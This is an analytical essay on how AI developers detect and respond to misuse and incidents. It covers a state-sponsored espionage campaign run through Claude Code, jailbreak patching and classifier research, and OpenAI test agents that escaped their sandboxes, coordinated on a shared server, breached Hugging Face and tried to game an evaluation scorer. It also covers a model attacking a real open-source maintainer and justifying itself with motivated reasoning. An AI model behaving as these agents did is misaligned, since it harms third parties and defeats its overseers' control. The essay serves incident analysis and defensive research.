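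Five days is a poor forecast of response times in harder cases. It is closer to a minimum for a fault that users have to report, since OpenAI had no patch to write and almost nothing to test. A developer facing a new jailbreak often can't fix it by withdrawing an update and has to retrain a classifier instead.

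## Misuse of hosted models: an espionage campaign and the patching of jailbreaks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into the computer systems of companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The users were deliberately working around the model's training, so a rollback like the one that ended the GPT-4o episode would have achieved little. Anthropic could ban their accounts or change its safeguards so that the same approach would fail for anyone.

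### Ten days to map one campaign

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

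Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. A classifier that read one request at a time would have found little to block. Sustained activity eventually exposed the group. At the campaign's peak, Claude carried out several operations a second, far more than a human team could have done.

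Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign went. It banned accounts as it found them, so containment began well before the investigation was complete. It also notified affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data. Afterwards, the company improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

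The ten days cover only part of the response time. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. It also gave no date for the improved classifiers.

Ten days is also slow compared with some attacks. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Others copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. When attacks are this fast, an investigation that takes days mainly protects later victims.

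### Doubts about the espionage report

Some researchers doubted that the operation was as automated as claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, described the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Anthropic's own account partly supports these doubts. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

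The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the time was very small, but it included the decision to go ahead with the attack.

Other critics objected that nobody could check the story. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, made this complaint in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a marketing stunt. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models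 out of existence. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too.

The missing indicators matter more for rapid response than the disputed percentage. Anthropic can ban an account, but it can't search a chemical company's networks for intruders. It notified the victims it knew of, but other organisations had no traces to look for. Publishing indicators was feasible, since the security firm Volexity had included them in a report on another suspected Chinese group a month earlier. Anthropic's September 2026 report also gives indicators for several of the groups it covers.

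### The method outlives the accounts

Anthropic banned the accounts it had found one group using, but this did not stop that group or others from using the same method, in which software divides an attack into tasks, assigns them to several copies of a model and tracks the results. Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that this method had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Anyone can now download free software that provides much of what the method requires.

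Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, and a group in Hunan, China, that targeted roughly fifty organisations and had two undergraduates among its operators. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they give little indication of how common such attacks are. However, they show that people with far fewer resources than a state can now run campaigns of this kind.

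The September 2026 report also describes attackers who are hard to stop with bans because they use other people's accounts. Companies connect their software to Claude with a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. Criminals search public code and apps for keys that customers have accidentally exposed, or steal them during a break-in. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his requests blended in with those of the real owners. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off an innocent customer until they install a new one, and the attacker can switch to another.

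Others open accounts in bulk. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. Their traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Bans are still useful, partly because investigators can learn from the record each one leaves. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers. A patch like this also works against other users who try the same method. How well this approach works depends on how many examples a developer needs to make a patch and how wide a range of attacks the patch blocks.

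### An experiment in patching from one example

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response to jailbreaks as an alternative to seeking a perfect defence, because attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. Developers would expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and block the whole family of similar attacks after seeing a few examples.

The important step is using a language model to turn a few observed jailbreaks into many. The model summarises how each one works and writes new prompts that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. The researchers asked for 1,000 variants of each type of jailbreak. Many were poor, and some no longer contained a harmful request, but enough were usable for training.

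RapidResponseBench measures how well a defence blocks jailbreaks after learning from examples of them. It applies six published types of jailbreak to three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplies the examples that the defence can learn from, and the second tests it on new attacks of the same type. The third tests it on altered versions of each type, like those a misuser might make after a known jailbreak stops working. The targets were three language models, including GPT-4o, each behind a classifier that reads a user's request before the model does.

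They compared five ways to adapt the defence:

| Defence | How it uses the examples and variants | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier on them | Best on both seen and altered attacks |
| Regex | Writes text patterns that match them | Strong on seen attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple statistical filter on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
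| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the rules to the user's request | Gained little from extra variants |

Guard fine-tuning produced the 240-fold (99.6%) reduction in successful attacks after a single example of each type. For altered attacks, the reduction was 93.6%. Out of 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded without the patch, about 4 would still succeed if they were of the same type as the examples, and about 64 if they were altered.

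The generated variants made the retraining much more effective. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the single examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less than writing more of them. The retraining took a single pass through about 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless, which a developer could probably run in hours.

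All five defences caused more false refusals, which the researchers measured on WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT. Guard fine-tuning caused the smallest increase. After retraining the classifier, the researchers set its blocking threshold so that refusals on the training data stayed at their old level. That data included harmless WildChat requests, which were probably new to the original classifier. Guard fine-tuning's result may therefore come partly from the classifier adapting to WildChat rather than learning to recognise jailbreaks. A company whose classifier was already trained on its own traffic would not get that benefit.

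The altered attacks were also easier to block than real ones, because the researchers did not design them to defeat the new patch. They acknowledged that someone who knew how the defence adapts might exploit it.

### Classifiers in service at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's deployed classifiers work similarly. The company writes a list of principles for what Claude may and may not discuss, has a language model generate training examples from the list, and trains the classifier on them. The main system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's figures, reported in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026), suggest that the first version stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. But it also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary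 traffic.

Even such small percentages produce many refusals on a busy service. If a service handles 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 38,000 refusals, and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000. If 100 of the 10 million requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 4,900 of those 5,000 refusals are false.

Anthropic's own testers later found two kinds of attack that got past the first version, which had checked questions and answers separately. An answer that looks innocent alone may be dangerous when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed this gap by having one classifier read the answer together with the question, which was safer but took 50% more computation. They then added a lighter check in front, so that this classifier read only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the lighter check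 with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals while it writes. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

| System | Computing cost (older version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
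| Cheap classifier first | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. The cost savings are large and clear. Most of the fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% came before the new design, since the older version in the comparison already refused only 0.073% of traffic.

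The gain in security is less certain than it appears in the table, because the last row depends on a single jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the older version, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. However, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works on nearly any question in the field) for the final system. Experts outside the programme had found such jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with much effort and automated tools.

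A successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

OpenAI also uses two tiers of classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier flags conversations on topics such as biology, and a second, which needs more computing power, examines only those. CybersecAsia reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6. Both companies work voluntarily with AISI to find and repair weaknesses, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI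 developers to improve model security*.

AISI's results suggest that safeguards are improving but remain breakable. UKTN (2025) reports that by December 2025 its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up roughly 40-fold from minutes in earlier tests. They still bypassed every system they tested. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In his comparison, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A company that neglects its classifiers therefore can't count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

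Some weaknesses also can't be fixed with new training examples. CyberScoop reports that government testers once found a universal jailbreak so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards rather than patch them. The older classifiers had a similar fault because they assessed questions and answers separately and so lacked the information they needed. To fix such weaknesses, the developer has to change the equivalent of a vaccine's platform as well as its sequence, which takes much longer.

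### Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks

Developers can patch a jailbreak only after they learn of it, and paying people to find jailbreaks can help them learn sooner. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, each a forbidden question about weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over eight days. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a single universal jailbreak. In a later programme Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system. Finding a flaw before release is much better than finding it afterwards, because no users are exposed and the patch need not be rushed.

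The prize may need to grow as the safeguards improve. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours on its newest classifiers and found one serious jailbreak, which was not universal. If finding a universal one took that many hours in total, a $25,000 prize would pay about $14 an hour, less than skilled people could earn elsewhere, including from criminals.

The existing programmes also exclude some researchers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. To report weapons-related ones, a researcher has to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grading scheme that the company keeps secret. Researchers who are turned down have nowhere safe to send a dangerous finding, and publishing it would let others misuse it before a patch exists. Anthropic's general security programme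 excludes jailbreaks, though the company provides an email address for reporting them.

Anthropic later expanded its reporting arrangements when it brought back Fable 5 in July 2026. It launched a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It took both steps after seeing the problems that can arise when a finding does not come through such channels.

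### How long the Fable 5 patch took

The Fable 5 jailbreak probably has the best-documented timeline of any public case of a developer patching a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials about its researchers' finding on the evening of Thursday 11 June 2026, two days after the model's release. At least five other companies called officials too. Users had lost access by about 10 pm on Friday, so containment took about a day from Amazon's call. The lasting repair took until the end of the month.

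Anthropic did not break down those 18 days, but judging by Peng and colleagues' experiment, retraining probably took up a small part of them.

Anthropic and the government largely agreed on what the researchers had done but disagreed about how much it mattered. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, also links the order to Anthropic's failure to act at once.

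Such disputes are hard to avoid in cybersecurity. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, but programmers have to find a vulnerability before they can fix it. A classifier for cyberattacks therefore has to distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones that may be worded identically.

The industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and Anthropic has since published a draft of one. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

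- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

Such a scale would probably have narrowed the argument in June without settling it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on what it added. But Anthropic also called the technique relatively simple, which would raise its score for ease of use. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two scores, and a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has an interest in the result.

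For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". This is useful, but it sets no deadline for confirming severity, and severity was the point in dispute over Fable 5. A developer could act sooner by containing a possible jailbreak while its severity is still disputed, for instance by lowering its classifier's threshold for a few days. This would block many more requests but keep the model available for others.

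### False refusals accumulate

Each patch blocks some harmless requests along with the attack. If a developer adds a separate filter for every new jailbreak, and the filters make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests refused is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the share that one filter refuses and n is the number of filters. With one filter that refuses 0.05%, the loss is hardly noticeable. With 20 such filters, F is about 1%, or one harmless request in a hundred.

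Retraining a single classifier on all the known attacks avoids this simple addition, and the developer can also set the threshold to keep refusals constant, as Peng and colleagues did. But a classifier that has to recognise more kinds of attack without refusing more requests may start to miss some that it used to catch. The release test for a patch should therefore include old jailbreaks as well as the new one and a large sample of ordinary requests.

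Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model, and users complained that its safeguards were too broad even before the June patch made the classifier stricter with routine coding work. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users get an answer instead of a refusal. The weaker answer may still be a real loss for someone with an urgent security problem.

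Developers can repair false refusals too, but they seem to do it more slowly. On 7 August, 59 days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic updated its separate biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The requests that Fable 5 now handles itself include everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. So for nearly two months, a large majority of the diverted biology requests were ones Anthropic later judged safe for Fable 5 to answer. Jailbreaks get urgent attention because one might cause a disaster, whereas false refusals do a small amount of harm to each of many people.

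### Attackers who adapt, and attacks nobody sees

Attackers can also learn from each patch. The Russian group in Anthropic's September 2026 report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. The group was evading ordinary antivirus protection, but someone could presumably automate attacks on a safety classifier in much the same way. Defenders have an advantage with hosted models because every attempt passes through the developer's servers, and a long run of blocked requests can lead to a ban. Stolen keys weaken that advantage by letting an attacker spread the attempts over many customers' accounts.

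Patching from examples also requires somebody to recognise the first one. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify a successful jailbreak by examining the model's answers afterwards, which requires keeping the conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 partly for this purpose, and acknowledged that the change caused real problems with its customers. Hospitals and law firms, for instance, have good reasons not to want copies of their conversations stored elsewhere.

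Misuse is even harder to recognize when no single conversation looks wrong, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. A training example would then have to contain a whole pattern of requests. RapidResponseBench doesn't test whether a system can detect such patterns.

The amount of harm done before the first detection also matters. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response most suitable when each failure does limited damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. Fraud often fits that description, and so might a weapons project in which someone needs help with hundreds of steps. If one answer were enough to cause a catastrophe, a patch the next day would protect only against later attackers. The developer would have to rely on safeguards already in place or withhold the capability. Even when a patch works, a misuser may switch to a downloadable model that no provider can patch.

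## AI agents that attacked outside systems in July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a control incident, meaning that an AI agent broke the limits its operator had set without being told to. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so there was no hostile customer to ban.

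The attack came from OpenAI's internal testing. An unreleased research model carried out most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part, but OpenAI was running it without its classifiers and with other safeguards reduced, to measure its full hacking ability. OpenAI therefore did not need to send users a patch and could in principle stop every copy itself. Even so, 54 days passed between the agents' first known unauthorised access to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

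### Signals from May to July

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could fetch software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note on this server on 12 May, asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet.

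| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that ends the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The server fails, and responders find signs that someone has taken control of it | Staff rebuild it, and hacking tests resume on 7 July |
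| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and discloses the incident on 21 July |

In the hacking test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In OpenAI's evaluations, every model has failed the same 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and the board let them share what they found.

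METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They had administrator access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running commands on one machine.

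Six weeks after the break-in, the two reports still gave different motives for it. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had reconstructed the answers within hours, but expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not built that check. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

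### Dividing up the 64 days

OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model's family on 29 July, 64 days after the first unauthorised internet access. The response began with the alert of 19 July, 54 days after that first access, and lasted 10 days. The alert came eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI took the most urgent steps within about a day of the alert. It began stopping the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Finding every copy of the model took longer. A developer can control every copy of a model without knowing where they are all running. On 23 July staff reported that all work using the model's family had stopped, but they later found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

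On 27 June, 32 days into the 54, the on-call staff already knew that agents in a hacking test were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI did not recognise how serious this was for another 22 days. Better sensors could have shortened the first 32 days, but the remaining delay came from a failure to characterise the activity.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

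OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. People closer to the work had seen it in late May and again in late June. The company had no agreed list of agent behaviours that staff had to escalate. OpenAI's own agents were acting like intruders, which did not fit the usual division between a safety team that looks for harmful outputs and a security team that looks for intruders.

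OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so an agent scanning a network may look like it is doing its assigned task. Stopping the test would also have interrupted research because of only a suspicion.

Stopping that run alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from runs that began on or after 7 July. But the alert came 14 days before the break-in, which left enough time to investigate the message board and change the conditions of the later runs.

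The outage of 4 July gave OpenAI another chance. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, but treated this mainly as a weakness in the software. They took the server offline, withdrew the shared password that agents had been using, blocked the vulnerable routes and told JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. The first three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the repair worked against at least some of the old methods, but agents found a new way onto the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuild.

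The repair closed particular routes but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board existed, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploring parts of the system they were not supposed to use. This exploration became more common during one of the training runs. The repair was therefore like a text filter that blocks a known jailbreak but misses an altered one. A lasting repair would have required changing the model's training or closing off the network much more completely.

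OpenAI also missed a clue from outside the company. Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in within five days of the first intrusion, three days before OpenAI's decisive alert. OpenAI learned of the break-in from that announcement, much as the FDA had learned from the press how few laboratories could use the CDC's test kit. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and did not suspect its own agents.

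### Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide

OpenAI's new rules are aimed at the delay between a warning and a decision. The company has extended monitoring of its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to training and testing of its most advanced models. Previously it had concentrated this monitoring on coding work inside the company. The new procedure has these steps:

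- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of picking up concerning activity.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.
- If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

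The third step matters most because it makes stopping the default. Under the new rule, the staff on 27 June would have needed a conclusive reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part and who may order a pause.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. A team that took a full hour to receive the alert and decide would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents read these secrets.

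OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time under the new rules. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so catching it again is a weak test of how the monitoring will handle an unfamiliar one. The number of harmless runs it would interrupt also matters, since staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. And OpenAI already had two weeks' warning from the June alert, but nobody stopped the activity.

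The monitoring is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a related system, which reads signals inside the model, adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI now requires it for its most capable training runs. Anthropic's first jailbreak classifiers added about as much, but later designs added far less, so the cost of monitoring may also fall.

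In September a model in training found a way onto the internet, which tested the new arrangements. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had cut the time to notice a breach from weeks to minutes, and the main delay was now in stopping the model, which took about 91% of the total time.

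### The pause in training and the lasting repair

In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones. The pause covered the kind of training in which the agents had learned to look for ways around their limits, but it was much narrower than a halt to AI development.

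The attack on Hugging Face was not the only reason for these measures. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. OpenAI would have had to do this work anyway, but the attack made it more urgent.

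The repair was mostly a change to the environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments with several independent barriers. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the barriers. This was a useful release test because the patch had to hold against agents that search for gaps. The models found ways out of hardened sandboxes, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The account appeared 95 days after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

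### How much outsiders could examine

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days over three visits. They read messages from the board and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, using other AI agents to help. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing so much while its own inquiry was still under way.

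But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed the investigators at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction.

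A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for severe incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's own report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of its employees' reasoning.

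The criticism is strongest on response times. METR could check what the agents did, but outsiders can judge the decisions of 27 June and early July only from OpenAI's account. A crash investigator would ask the people on call what they had seen and whom they had told. Without such interviews, outsiders can't tell whether the new rules address the reason the staff let the test continue.

### Replaying an attack at the AI Security Institute

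Another attack that July shows how long it can take to explain an agent's behaviour after someone has stopped it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. One was Claude Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers by invitation and without Fable's safety classifiers. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

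In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the episode lasted 34.5 hours. The maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

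According to AISI's incident report, quoted by Willison (2026), the activity took place from 25 to 28 July. The institute noticed it on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. Detection therefore took up to three days. AISI published what had happened on 4 August but did not explain why until 23 October, 87 days after it noticed the activity.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code.

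On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers replaced misleading words in that summary with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification.

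After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

So the mistake about the maintainer can't be the whole explanation. The facts changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition changed its behaviour most of the time, which makes prohibitions useful as a quick containment measure. OpenAI similarly found in preliminary experiments that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Neither result justifies relying on instructions alone, since a long task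 gives an agent many chances to ignore them.

### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave poor reasons. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers. In 90% of them, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. About a third included the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have intended this route.

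All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help them finish a task. The pattern fits their explanation, but they could not test it directly because they had no access to details of the training. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect everything that produces its behaviour.

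This is a problem for the kind of monitor OpenAI now relies on. OpenAI's agents were often explicit about cheating, but an agent that describes its target as part of an exercise gives the monitor an innocent explanation. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. A monitor that also checks what an agent is connecting to would depend less on the agent's description of what it is doing.

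Other models behaved similarly. In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would cause real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The researchers then built 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. None of the other six models did so in more than 8% of runs, and Anthropic's newest model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, never did.

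The low rates for newer Claude models may be due partly to better recognition of tests, and not only to a successful patch. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from this awareness. The result for GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

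This is a serious problem for rapid response, because a release test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. AISI could still switch off internet access and build real-time monitoring without knowing why Mythos 5 had attacked. A developer retraining the model has a harder task, because the training may remove the behaviour only in situations that the model recognises as tests.

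### Searching old transcripts

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. Such searches can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time, but can also miss some.

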